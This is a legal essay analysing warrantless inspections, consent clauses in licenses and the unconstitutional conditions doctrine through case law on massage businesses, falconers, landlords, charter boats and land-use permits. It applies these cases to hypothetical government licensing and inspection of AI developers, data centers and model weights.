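Billings, Montana, adopted an inspection program for massage businesses to deter prostitution and sex trafficking. Businesses could not refuse inspectors access, and therapists had to open interior and exterior doors on request, although inspectors could not interrupt a treatment lasting two hours or less. Inspectors could also examine records, storage areas and cabinets.

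In *Vondra v. City of Billings* (2025), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit left most of these terms in place for commercial premises. It agreed with the trial court that massage therapy was closely regulated in Montana. The city had limited the searches to business hours, when clients and staff were present, and to places and records that might reveal trafficking or prostitution.

But one clause allowed inspectors and police to look for violations of "any law" within their jurisdiction. The court upheld an order blocking that clause for all massage businesses because the clause let officials conduct general searches. An AI license that let inspectors check a developer's compliance with "all applicable laws" would be open to the same challenge, even if the rest of the inspection program were carefully limited.

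The remaining terms were invalid for therapists who worked alone from home. The terms implied that inspectors could enter private living areas, and the city could not show that it had meant to exclude those areas. One of these therapists, Podolak, also won her challenge to the license condition because it made her choose between accepting unconstitutional searches and giving up her home practice.

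Angie Hall might have done better under the Ninth Circuit's approach. That court relied on its 1985 ruling that inspections of home day care businesses must be limited to the areas children use and the times when children are present. The Sixth Circuit allowed inspectors into the Halls' bedrooms. The difference could matter to small AI developers that work from home, especially in California, where Ninth Circuit precedent applies.

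### Permits that require tracking

A permit can also require its holder to carry a device that reports to the government. Federal fishing regulators required charter boats, which take paying customers out to fish, to install equipment that transmitted their location. A trial court upheld the rule, reasoning that fishing in general is closely regulated.

By the Tenth Circuit's account in the kennel case, the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023). The Fifth Circuit said the location requirement appeared to be a search. It also treated charter fishing as a separate industry. Federal law distinguished it from commercial fishing, and charter boats accounted for only a tiny share of all fishing. The danger of overfishing by the wider industry therefore did not show that charter boats were closely regulated.

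Other courts have allowed tracking. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld Chicago's requirement that food trucks carry GPS devices, and in 2024 a federal judge in Maine dismissed a challenge to the tracking of lobster boats. The Fifth Circuit's distinction would be little help to lobster boat owners, since lobster fishing is commercial fishing.

A tracker is less intrusive than a visit in that no official enters and the device records only certain facts. But a location device can report continuously, while a Kansas kennel inspection lasted an hour or two. Because no inspector comes to the door, the owner also cannot refuse entry and ask for a warrant each time. The same would be true of a compute authorization that required constant reports on how a data center used its chips. The operator's main chance to object would be when the government first demanded the equipment.

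### A landlord who would not sign

Brian Herschfus rented out several houses in Oak Park, Michigan. The city required landlords of one- and two-family homes to renew their licenses every two years and to sign an affidavit permitting an inspection before it issued the license. For later inspections, a landlord could refuse entry and make the inspector get an administrative warrant, except in an emergency.

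When his license expired, Herschfus tried to submit the form with the consent language altered. The city rejected it and withheld the license. He kept renting, received about a thousand dollars in fines, and eventually faced misdemeanor charges for renting without a license. No inspector had entered any of his houses without consent or a warrant.

In *Herschfus v. City of Oak Park* (2025), the Sixth Circuit let Herschfus challenge the condition, as the Ninth Circuit had let falconers challenge theirs, but upheld it. The majority asked whether the search was reasonable "as a condition of a discretionary benefit or privilege". It compared Oak Park's requirement with airport screening, drug tests for student athletes and, most closely, the welfare visits in *Wyman*. The inspection protected the tenants, the city had no plans for surprise or forced entry, and housing inspectors do not investigate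 crimes. As in *Wyman*, refusing meant losing a benefit but was not a crime. The majority also cited the Supreme Court's remark in *See* about inspections before a business opens.

The comparison with *Wyman* is weakest on the consequences of refusal. The majority reasoned that Herschfus faced charges for renting without a license, not for refusing an inspection. It said that Barbara James too might have faced prosecution if she had stolen welfare money after the city cut off her benefits. But James would have been taking money that was not hers, while Herschfus was renting out his own houses. For someone who already runs a business, making it a crime to continue without a license can create nearly as much pressure to consent as making refusal a crime.

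### Does the conditions doctrine add anything?

The table compares what officials could have done without the license or permit term with what happened to that term in court.

| Search | Could officials have made it without the term? | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Barns at Yonkers | Yes | Upheld the search without relying on the waiver |
| Two dormitory rooms at Yonkers | No | Refused to treat the waiver as consent |
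| Dangerous vacant buildings in Saginaw | Yes, after a hearing | Upheld the form |
| Hall's child care home | The trial judge thought not; the appeals court relied on consent | Upheld the clause |
| Routine inspections of Kansas kennels | No | Barred the state from requiring consent at renewal |
| Commercial massage premises in Billings | Yes, except under the "any law" clause | Upheld the other terms |
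| Homes of massage therapists working alone | No | Blocked the terms |
| First inspection of Oak Park rentals | Not over an objection without a warrant or a chance for review, except in an emergency | Upheld the condition |

Except for Hall's home and Oak Park, the outcome for the consent clause depended on whether the search was legal. This suggests that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine adds little to the Fourth Amendment analysis. In *Benjamin*, the Sixth Circuit described what looked like a complicated conditions claim as a straightforward Fourth Amendment claim. In the kennel appeal, Kansas did not dispute that the two claims would succeed or fail together, and the trial court later decided the conditions claim almost automatically. The Second Circuit rejected the racetrack waiver without invoking the doctrine.

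But even if the kennel searches were unreasonable without consent, Kansas still has an argument. Consent can make an otherwise unlawful search lawful, and a Kansas statute deemed Johnson to have consented. To rule for him, a court needs a reason to disregard that consent. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine provides one, because it bars the government from using a license to obtain permission for a search it may not conduct on its own authority.

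Ordinary consent law may not be enough to protect an AI company, though a skeptic could argue that it is. A judge could find that people who agree to searches to keep their livelihoods do not agree freely. That argument might work for a groom living at a racetrack, but it would be harder for an AI company to make. The Second Circuit relied partly on the lack of evidence that the racetrack workers knew they could refuse, and a company with a legal department would know. Its lawyers would need the court's other reason, that the government had made an unreasonable demand, which is essentially the unconstitutional conditions doctrine.

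The doctrine can also help the government. Oak Park wanted to conduct its first inspection without getting a warrant or giving landlords a chance to object beforehand. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that entering over Herschfus's objection without either safeguard could violate *Camara* and *Patel*. But it let the city require his consent because it considered the bargain reasonable. If the court had asked only, as the Kansas court did, whether Oak Park could conduct the same search without his consent, Herschfus would have had a much stronger case.

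The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Oak Park wanted one inspection before issuing each license and accepted that it might need warrants later, while Kansas wanted continuing access without warrants. Even after losing, Kansas kept its power to inspect a kennel before licensing it for the first time. An agency licensing AI models could rely on *Herschfus* if it inspected each model once before release and used administrative warrants afterward. An agency that demanded consent to unannounced inspections for the life of the license would have to explain why its program was more necessary than Kansas's.

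## Who can challenge a consent clause, and can rewording it end the case?

Brian Herschfus could easily show that Oak Park's consent requirement harmed him, because he refused to sign and the city withheld his license. Most licensees sign, and if no inspector ever visits them, it is less obvious that they have been harmed. A federal court will hear only plaintiffs who have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy.

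Three California falconers, who train birds of prey to hunt, tested whether signing a consent clause is enough to let someone challenge it. They sued on October 30, 2018, according to Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting Defendants' Request for Extension of Time*. The case ended in April 2026 without a ruling on whether the state could demand their consent.

### What the falconers signed

California falconers must renew their licenses every year. State inspectors may visit unannounced on any day, at a reasonable hour and with the falconer present. They may examine or copy the required records at any time. Under the old rules, each applicant certified that "my facilities, equipment, or raptors are subject to unannounced inspection". The applicant also agreed to abide by the license conditions, the state's Fish and Game Code and the regulations under it. The state had to reject any application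 without this certification.

The first of those sentences, read alone, is a notice clause. The second made the form a consent clause, because the regulations applicants promised to follow included the inspection power.

The inspections could take place in or near falconers' homes. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Stavrianoudakis v. USFWS* (2024), Eric Ariyoshi kept his falcon in an enclosure 30 feet from his home, and Scott Timmons kept three birds right beside his home. Peter Stavrianoudakis's falcon lived mostly in the bedroom he shared with his wife, Katherine. She and the American Falconry Conservancy, a group with about 100 members, joined the suit.

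The plaintiffs challenged the inspection power in one claim and the requirement to agree to it in another. In its *CDFW Motion to Dismiss* (2019), the California Department of Fish and Wildlife argued that the inspections fell within the exception for closely regulated industries. No court ruled on that argument. The trial court dismissed both claims because nobody had inspected the falconers under the current rules. On a different part of the suit, the parties agreed to a November 2022 judgment under which the state stopped enforcing parts of a rule on using falcons for education and media work, according to the department's *Falconry License* page.

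### Signing as an injury

In July 2024 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to revive the claim about the certification. The majority found that the injury was the "forced choice" between keeping Fourth Amendment rights and getting a license, which a falconer faced at every renewal, whether or not an inspector ever came. It rejected California's argument that the harm was speculative. If the falconers gave up nothing until an unlawful search took place, the majority reasoned, the state was collecting a waiver that had no effect, which "defies logic".

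The majority relied heavily on *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), in which the Supreme Court let a landowner sue after he refused a permit condition and lost the permit. Under *Koontz*, the doctrine forbids the government from pressuring people into giving up rights, whether or not the pressure works. The falconers, by contrast, had given in and received their licenses, so the majority also cited an earlier case about a permit that a city had granted with conditions attached. It then stated that a person is injured both when the government gives a benefit in exchange for a right and when it withholds the benefit because the person refuses to give up the right.

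This got the falconers into court but did not mean that they would win. The majority expressly left open whether the condition was valid.

All three judges agreed that the direct challenge to the inspection power failed. Stavrianoudakis described a search of his home in about 1983, and Timmons a visit from officers in 1992, but both came long before the current rules. The Conservancy pointed to four other members whom officials had inspected between 2004 and 2017. Each had received one visit, which might support a claim for damages but did not show that another was likely. The plaintiffs offered no figures on how often California inspected falconers. The Ninth Circuit contrasted this with a Supreme Court case in which authorities brought between 20 and 80 enforcement actions a year.

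Katherine Stavrianoudakis had no license and had signed nothing, so she had only the direct claim, which failed with the others. Her husband could sue over the form he had signed, but she could not, even though his signature could have allowed an inspector into her bedroom. A data center's customers would be in a similar position if its operator had agreed to inspections that exposed their records.

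The Conservancy could challenge the certification on its members' behalf. An AI trade association could presumably do the same, so no single developer would have to sue its own regulator.

The claim against the US Fish and Wildlife Service failed as premature. A federal regulation requires states to collect a signed agreement to unannounced inspections, but the Service had handed falconry licensing in California over to the state. The falconers would have had to show that the Service might someday take licensing back and impose the same condition itself.

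### The dissent

Judge Sidney Thomas thought the majority had opened a loophole. The falconers could not challenge the inspections directly because no search was likely, but the majority let them challenge the consent they had signed. He wrote that no federal court had ever found that consenting was itself an injury without an actual or imminent search. In the land-use cases behind *Koontz*, the permit decision immediately changed what owners could do with their property, but signing the consent had no comparable immediate effect on a falconer.

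He also doubted that the falconers had surrendered a right, because they had not shown that any future inspection would be unreasonable. Under the circuit's own decision in *Scott*, the case of the Nevada defendant awaiting trial, someone who signs a consent can still object to a search later. If so, the falconers lost no right by signing. Thomas warned that people could now challenge airport pat-downs, roadside sobriety tests and building inspections as soon as they agreed to them.

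*Scott* supports Thomas less than he suggests, because the court still gave the signature some weight. Signing therefore puts a falconer at some disadvantage in any later dispute. The disadvantage may be slight, but the state imposes it on the day of signing. Thomas's argument about precedent is stronger. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the majority, and some may prefer his view.

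### California rewrites the form

After the 2024 ruling, the falconers' lawyer said they would argue in the trial court that officials need a warrant to enter their homes, according to *Victory for falconer at the Ninth Circuit* (Yeatman, 2024), an article from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the falconers. Meanwhile, the state began amending the certification.

Applicants still agree to abide by "all conditions of this license" but no longer promise to obey the Fish and Game Code and the regulations, according to the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Case as Moot* (2026). Since the inspection power is in the regulations, the court concluded that signing the form no longer meant agreeing to inspection. The court did not rely on the separate sentence in which applicants acknowledged that their facilities were "subject to unannounced inspection".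 By that reasoning, a form that kept the acknowledgment but dropped the promise would contain only a notice clause.

A case is moot when the court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. The falconers argued that their case was not moot because "conditions of this license" could include accepting inspections. The judge replied that if the phrase already covered the regulations, the deleted words would have been redundant. That is a normal way to read a legal text, but the result is odd here because if a licensee can lose the license for refusing an inspection, accepting inspections is a condition of the license in the ordinary sense of the word.

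A defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct, because it could resume that conduct after the case ends. Courts presume that a government agency acts in good faith, but the agency must still show that the change is likely to last. The Eastern District of California found that this change was likely to last because the power to restore the old wording belonged to a separate body, the Fish and Game Commission, which would need to complete a substantial rulemaking process. The falconers called the amendment a strategic attempt to avoid losing on the merits, but the judge declined to take "such a cynical view".

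They had a more concrete reason to fear a reversal, because the federal regulation still requires states to collect the signed agreement. The judge considered this too speculative, because federal officials would have to threaten California's whole falconry program over one sentence, and the state would then have to give in. No appeal appears to have been reported.

### Was the change cosmetic?

The falconers also argued that the new form did not improve their position, because the state could immediately suspend a falconer who refused an inspection. The court answered that a power to inspect at some unspecified time is different from a requirement to consent now.

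The falconers were right that an inspector can still arrive without notice and that a falconer who turns the inspector away still risks the license. The amendment helps that falconer in any later court case, because the state would have to defend the inspection on its merits without citing the falconer's signed consent. Suspension would also give the falconer standing, since the Ninth Circuit counted losing a benefit for refusing to give up a right as an injury. But the falconer must risk the license to get a ruling on the inspection. Roland Camara faced much the same problem with San Francisco's housing inspectors.

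The dismissal follows fairly directly from the 2024 decision, which had tied the injury to the act of agreeing. Licensees can challenge a consent clause as soon as they sign it, at least in the Ninth Circuit, but an inspection power without one may be safe from suit until a search happens or is clearly likely. An agency may therefore be able to delay a court challenge by leaving consent out of its form, though it then can't argue that the licensee agreed. An agency whose inspections are lawful anyway doesn't need that argument, so a consent clause is worth the risk of an early lawsuit mainly to an agency that doubts its own authority.

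A duty to keep records can be even harder to challenge. California requires federally licensed gun dealers to run a digital recording system on their premises, and some dealers argued that a search began when recording started. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in *Richards v. Newsom* (2026) because the dealers had not alleged that the state had entered their premises or accessed the recordings. By the same logic, a data center that had to log its customers' computing use would probably have no Fourth Amendment claim until officials asked for the logs. The reasoning would apply less easily to a device that sent the data straight to the government, like the trackers on charter boats.

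### Damages, injunctions and evidence

At most, the falconers could have won an order letting them renew without the certification. The inspection power would have remained, because they had no standing to challenge it. The kennel owners in Kansas won broader protection, against both the condition and routine surprise inspections.

Even a trivial damages award can matter. In the Billings massage case, the trial court awarded $1 in nominal damages because the city had made Podolak choose between the searches and her home practice. The city objected that she had challenged only the text of the ordinance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award, relying on the falconers' case to hold that the forced choice was itself a "completed" injury.

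A plaintiff who has already been injured may be able to continue a case after the government rewords a consent clause. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a request for nominal damages can keep a case going after the disputed policy has ended. The falconers had asked only for a declaration and an injunction, and they could not easily have added a claim for nominal damages. Plaintiffs can sue a city such as Billings for damages under federal civil rights law, but they cannot use that law to get damages from a state or from state officials sued in their official capacity. They can sue an official personally, though the official will often have immunity where the law is unsettled. Damages from a federal agency for a constitutional violation are even harder to get.

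If officials have already searched, the licensee may care more about the evidence than about the clause. A court that finds the consent clause void must still decide whether the search was lawful without it. The evidence remains admissible if the search was lawful, but otherwise a criminal court may exclude it, as the Ninth Circuit did with Raymond Scott's shotgun despite his signed consent.

In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court held that evidence need not be excluded when officials reasonably relied on a statute that was later found unconstitutional. The case arose from a warrantless inspection of a licensed wrecking yard under a state law that a federal court struck down the next day. Courts also generally don't apply the exclusionary rule in civil cases, so an agency might still be able to use the results of an unlawful search to revoke a license.

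### A developer's annual certification

Suppose California required AI developers to renew a deployment license every January and to sign this statement: "I agree to unannounced inspection of my offices, data centers and models under section 12." A developer signs, and no inspector comes. In February it sues the head of the licensing agency and asks the court to block both the consent clause and section 12.

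Under the 2024 ruling, the developer has standing to challenge the sentence. To challenge section 12 as well, it needs evidence that a visit is likely, such as records showing that the agency inspected most licensees last year. In June, before the court decides, the agency completes a formal rule change and deletes the sentence. The claim about the certification is probably moot, and the developer cannot save it by demanding $1 because the defendant is a state official acting in an official capacity.

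In August an inspector arrives under section 12. If the developer refuses entry, it risks suspension but gains a much stronger basis for a lawsuit. If it lets the inspector in, the agency may later argue that the developer consented at the time. A court would then have to decide whether the employee who admitted the inspector did so voluntarily, given the inspector's power over the company's license.

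The result could be different if the inspector had come in March, while the sentence was still in force, and had found files showing that the developer lied in its safety reports. In a prosecution, the developer could ask the court to exclude the files, and the state would reply that the inspector had reasonably relied on section 12. In a hearing to revoke the license, the agency could probably use them even if the search was unlawful.

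## Is permission to deploy a model a government benefit, and how closely must the inspection fit it?

The falconers got into court partly because of *Koontz*, a case about a building permit. The Supreme Court developed its most detailed test for permit conditions in a series of such cases, which landowners brought under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. That clause forbids government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The test applies to exactions, which are land, money or other things of value that government demands in return for a permit. If courts applied it to AI licenses, a consent clause would have to relate to the danger the license addresses and be roughly proportional to it.

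### A beach house and a bicycle path

James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a 504-square-foot bungalow on the California coast with a three-bedroom house. Their lot lay between two public beaches. The California Coastal Commission would permit the house only if they let the public walk across their stretch of sand. The Commission argued that the house would help block the view of the ocean and so discourage people from visiting the shore.

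In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the commission could refuse the permit to protect the view. If so, the commission could also grant the permit with a condition that served the same purpose, such as a limit on the house's height. It could even require the Nollans to provide a spot from which passersby could see the water. But the commission required a path for people already on the beach, which would not help people on the road see the water. The Court struck the condition down because it had no "essential nexus" to the reason for restricting building.

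Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority demanded too much precision and that a court should ask only whether the state could rationally have believed its measure would work. The majority worried that this lenient standard would let agencies get property without paying for it. It also warned in a footnote that agencies allowed to trade away their restrictions would adopt stricter ones than they wanted, so that they had something to trade. An AI agency could do the same by requiring licenses for harmless models and granting them to any developer that accepted inspection.

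*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much an agency may demand. Florence Dolan wanted to expand her store in Tigard, Oregon, and the city demanded part of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. A bigger store would plausibly cause more runoff and traffic, so there was a nexus. The Supreme Court held that the city also had to show "rough proportionality" between its demand and the effects of the project. As La Fetra explains, this requires an individualized finding about the development.

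The city did not have to calculate the effects exactly, but it had found only that the path "could" offset some of the extra traffic. It also never explained why preventing floods required a public greenway rather than a private one. An AI agency might face a similar objection if it had good reason to restrict what a developer does with a model but not to enter the developer's building.

### Applicants who refuse, and rules that cover everyone

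Coy Koontz wanted to develop 3.7 acres of his land in Orange County, Florida, and was willing to leave the rest undeveloped. According to La Fetra, the local water district also wanted him to spend up to $150,000 improving state-owned land miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. Florida's highest court ruled against him because the district had denied the permit instead of approving it with a condition, and because it had asked for money rather than land.

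The Supreme Court (2013) rejected both distinctions. Otherwise an agency could escape the test by making its demand before granting the permit instead of afterward. But the district had taken nothing from Koontz, so the Takings Clause did not itself entitle him to compensation. A developer that refused to sign a consent clause and then challenged it might likewise get no money.

In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that conditions written by a legislature are not exempt from the property test. El Dorado County, California, had charged George Sheetz $23,420 for traffic improvements before it would let him put a small prefabricated house on his land. The county's elected board had set the fee by a schedule based on the type of building and its location, and California's courts had exempted such fees from the test. The Court gave the example of a planning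 commission that denies an owner a building permit unless she hosts its annual holiday party in her backyard. That demand would be no more acceptable if a legislature made it. Congress therefore could not avoid the test by putting a consent clause in a statute instead of leaving it to an agency.

The Court did not decide whether a condition imposed on a whole class of properties must fit as closely as one aimed at a single property. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought it must, noting that the demand on Dolan had come from a comprehensive plan. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, stressed that the Court had never prohibited reasonable formulas for setting such conditions. The answer would matter if Congress demanded the same inspections of every developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Training compute is easy to measure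 but only roughly predicts how dangerous a model is.

### Pesticides and raisins

The government can defend a condition more easily when a court regards the permission as a benefit. To sell pesticides, the chemical company Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data. The law let the EPA disclose much of the data to the public and, after a period of exclusive use, rely on it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that this was a taking.

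In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. It reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can exclude others, and that the owner loses the property once others may use it. The weights of an unreleased AI model are probably trade secrets too, since a competitor with a copy could run the model without paying to train it.

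Monsanto nevertheless lost its claim for data it had submitted since October 1978. By then it knew the terms, which only had to be "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest". The Court treated the submission as a voluntary exchange for the economic advantages of registration. It also noted that pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation.

Data from 1972 to 1978 was different because the law at the time guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential. If the EPA broke that guarantee without adequate compensation, it would be taking Monsanto's property. An AI agency that promised to keep a developer's weights secret and later gave them to a rival would face the same claim. But an agency that had reserved the right to share them could cite the ruling on the post-1978 data.

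In *Nollan*, Brennan used *Monsanto* to argue that the Nollans could not reasonably expect to keep people off their beach, because the commission had announced its policy in advance. The majority answered that building on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'", even if the owner needs a permit. The commission could not turn that right into a benefit by announcing its terms. The Nollans had the same right even though they bought the land after the policy began.

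The Court returned to this distinction in a case about raisin growers. To support prices, a federal committee ordered them to hand over 47 percent of their 2002–03 crop and 30 percent of the next year's. The Horne family turned away the government's trucks and was fined more than $680,000. The Ninth Circuit compared the program to a land-use permit, reasoning that the Hornes could avoid the demand by planting something else.

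The Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) held that the raisin program took the growers' property. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government could not make growers hand over raisins without payment as a condition of selling the rest in interstate commerce. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* quotes the passage in which the Court declined to treat "basic and familiar uses of property" like a permit to sell hazardous chemicals.

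A developer would therefore do best if a court compared releasing a model to selling raisins, because the government could not demand something it would otherwise have to buy in exchange for permission to sell. If the court compared it to building a house, the government could impose conditions that satisfied nexus and rough proportionality. If the court compared it to registering a pesticide, the government might need only fair warning and a rational reason.

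### Is a model more like a pesticide?

The government's case would rest mainly on danger. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, permission to release it resembles permission to sell a hazardous chemical more than permission to sell fruit. The developer would need a better answer than that it built the model with its own money, because Monsanto had also spent its own money and the Court still described registration as a valuable government benefit. The developer also could not rely only on the fact that AI companies used to operate without a license, since there was no federal law on insecticides until 1910.

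The developer could reply that most people use AI models for ordinary tasks such as drafting letters and writing software. American companies can already release models without a federal license, so *Nollan* suggests that a new licensing law would not turn release into a benefit. The developer could also point out that the *Monsanto* Court relied on the long history of pesticide regulation as well as on the danger of pesticides. Congress had regulated them for more than seventy years by then, while proposals to license AI models are recent.

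The argument from danger is more convincing if the license requirement is narrow. A requirement that covered only models shown to have dangerous abilities would look much like pesticide registration. A license for every chatbot would be harder to distinguish from the raisin program, because the government would be treating permission to conduct an ordinary business as a benefit. The Court in *Horne* did not say how hazardous a product must be before permission to sell it becomes a benefit, and no court has applied the distinction to AI.

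### When the condition is access

The cases so far involved permanent public paths, money, data and raisins, but inspectors seek temporary entry. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six Supreme Court justices held that a California regulation was a taking because it let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. By giving organizers a right to enter, the state had appropriated the growers' right to keep people out, even though the access was part-time.

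Giving officials a right to enter a data center several times a year might seem to be a taking for the same reason. Justice Stephen Breyer raised this problem in his dissent, which, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog, listed inspection programs that the ruling might endanger, including food examinations and checks on licensed preschools.

The majority said such fears were unfounded. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property, because owners traditionally had no right to exclude an official conducting a reasonable search. The government may also require access in exchange for a permit, license or registration if the condition passes the nexus and proportionality test. The Court thought reasonable health and safety inspections should usually pass, and it cited federal laws on pesticides, drugs, hydroelectric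 projects and nuclear materials. The organizers' access failed because it was not related to any benefit the growers received or any risk they posed to the public.

*Cedar Point* is probably the best property precedent for an agency that wants to inspect AI companies, because the nuclear and pharmaceutical inspections it mentions are closer to AI safety inspections than a beach path is. But no inspection program was before the Court, so its remarks on inspections were not necessary to the decision. They also cover only "reasonable" inspections, which leaves open whether a particular inspection is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. An agency that used an AI safety license to look for tax fraud or labor violations could not easily call its visit a safety inspection.

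In *Cedar Point*, the Court also narrowed the difference between the tests for conditions on benefits and conditions on liberties. It cited *Monsanto* as an example of a health and safety program that would satisfy nexus and rough proportionality, although *Monsanto* had required only a rational relation. If lower courts follow *Cedar Point* on this, the government would have to show a close fit even when it grants a benefit. Whether deploying a model is more like selling pesticides or building a house would then matter less for inspections.

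### Different ways of getting computing power

How much the government gives a company also depends on how the company gets its computing power. The government gives the most when it lets a researcher train a model on a supercomputer at a federal laboratory, because the machine is public property and the laboratory can monitor what happens on it. *Horne* distinguished an older case for a similar reason. In that case, Maryland could lawfully require oyster packers to hand over some of their empty shells because the oysters had originally belonged to the state. But the laboratory's ownership of the computer would not justify a search of the researcher's own offices. In the terms of *AOSI*, the case about the anti-prostitution pledge, that search would fall outside the program.

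The government also gives something substantial when it leases land for a data center or hires an AI company. *Zap v. United States* (1946) shows what a contractor may agree to in return. Zap, an aeronautical engineer, did experimental work for the Navy under contracts that opened his accounts and records to inspection. An audit showed that he had billed the Navy more for a test pilot than he had paid, and prosecutors used a check from his files to convict him. The Supreme Court upheld the use of the check, reasoning that, to get the government's business, Zap had given up any privacy he might otherwise have claimed in documents related to those contracts.

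The Court vacated the judgment on other grounds in 1947, but it later cited *Zap* in *Schneckloth* as authority on consent. The case supports an audit clause in a contract to supply AI to the military more strongly than it supports a consent clause in a deployment license. The Navy was paying Zap's costs and needed to check his bills, whereas a licensing agency does not pay the licensee's costs. Zap's consent covered only records related to his contracts, and officials inspected them during business hours with his staff's cooperation. *Turley*, the architects' case, also shows that the government cannot demand every kind of waiver from its contractors.

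Export permission is harder to classify because the chips belong to a private seller. The Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and in 1904 it upheld a ban on importing substandard tea on that basis. *Horne* concerned domestic sales. BIS can therefore make a fairly good argument that permission to export is a benefit. The on-site reviews in its VEU program fit that benefit reasonably well, since they check compliance with the terms of the permission.

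The government gives the least when an American company buys chips from an American supplier with its own money and the law merely adds a license requirement. This form of compute authorization is the closest to selling raisins. The government would therefore have to rely on what the buyer could do with the chips. That argument might justify conditions on a cluster large enough to train the most capable models, but it would be much weaker against a university buying a few dozen chips for medical research.

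### A demand for model weights

Suppose a developer applies for a license to deploy a model. The agency may refuse it if the model would give users serious help in making biological weapons, and a court accepts this ground as legitimate. Before deciding, the agency demands a copy of the weights so its scientists can test for that ability.

The nexus is clear, because the agency would learn from the test whether the danger that would justify refusal exists. Unlike the viewing spot in *Nollan*, a test does not itself reduce any harm. But *Cedar Point* treats inspections as conditions that can satisfy the nexus requirement, so the difference is unlikely to matter.

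The harder issue is whether the agency needs its own copy of the model. It could question the model through the developer's interface, as a customer would. But the developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who has the weights can often remove those refusals with further training. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone could do this, so the agency has a strong reason to try it first. That reason is weaker if the developer plans to keep the weights on its own servers, though someone might still steal them.

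Even if the scientists need the weights, they may be able to work with them on a secure computer at the developer's premises. An agency that insisted on removing a copy would have to explain why, as Tigard should have explained why its greenway had to be public. The demand would be easier to defend if the agency used the copy only for the stated test and deleted it after a limited time. If the agency kept the weights indefinitely or shared them with other departments, it would be asking for much more than the test required.

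Now suppose the agency also demands the right to search all the company's files for as long as the license lasts, including payroll records, customer contracts, employees' messages and research on unrelated products. The agency could argue that any of these might reveal that the company had hidden bad test results. The connection is real for some files, such as internal safety reports on the licensed model. For payroll records, the argument resembles the one in *Nollan*, where the commission used the single word "access" to connect a view from the road with a path along the sand. The word "safety" could similarly connect a license to almost any document.

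The general search would probably fail on proportionality even if a court accepted the connection. The agency could instead ask for the test results and safety reports on the particular model, and seek more if it found signs of concealment. The agency would also demand the same general search however dangerous the model was.

If the court used *Monsanto*'s original standard instead, the general search would be more likely to be upheld. The developer knew the terms when it applied for permission, and looking for hidden test results is rationally related to safety. The demand for weights would probably pass under either standard, provided the agency limited how it used them. Whether the court treats deployment as a benefit or a liberty therefore matters most for broad demands.

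### Does the property test apply to search rights?

Courts have not settled whether nexus and rough proportionality govern waivers of search rights. In *Koontz*, the Supreme Court described the test as a special application of the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which also protects other constitutional rights. In *Sheetz*, it said that property rights should not be a "poor relation" of those other rights. An AI developer could argue by the same reasoning that its search rights should get no less protection than property rights.

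The Ninth Circuit moved partway toward combining the two when it relied on *Koontz* in the falconers' case. On the property-law blog inversecondemnation, a colleague of the lawyer who won that appeal welcomed the decision as another way to protect property. But the court did not say that California had to prove nexus and rough proportionality.

Courts have good reasons not to transfer the test automatically. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in *Sheetz* that it applies only if the government's demand would be a taking outside the permit process. Under *Cedar Point*, a reasonable search is not a taking, so the test would not apply to one. Government may take property if it pays for it, but payment can't make an unreasonable search lawful. An inspection condition could therefore survive a takings claim and still violate the Fourth Amendment.

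The Supreme Court has avoided the unconstitutional conditions doctrine in search cases, a practice Levine and colleagues criticize, and the Sixth Circuit focused on reasonableness in the Oak Park rental case. Both also weigh against the test.

The main difference between the property test and a reasonableness inquiry is how they treat the applicant's agreement. Sheetz paid his fee under protest and took his permit, and the Court did not treat the payment as defeating his claim. In *Dolan*, the Court put the burden on the city to justify its demand. A court could adopt that part of property law without the rest by giving a developer's agreement no weight until the agency had shown why it needed the access.

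## Could government require AI developers and data centers to waive search objections?

A government could probably require AI companies to accept limited inspections as a condition of a license, but it probably could not require them to waive every objection to a search. No court has ruled on either kind of condition. The result would depend mainly on whether officials could conduct the same search without the company's consent, but also on where the computers are and whose data they hold.

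### Could officials inspect without a warrant anyway?

If courts treated AI development as a closely regulated industry, a carefully written law could authorize warrantless inspections, and developers would give up little by consenting to them. The government's best authority is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In July 1978, a federal inspector was checking whether a Wisconsin quarry company had fixed 25 safety violations when its president, Douglas Dewey, told him to get a warrant. The trial court thought federal regulation of such quarries, which began in 1966, was too recent to justify warrantless inspection.

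The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter more than its age. The Court made its remark about nuclear power and other "new or emerging industries" in explaining this point.

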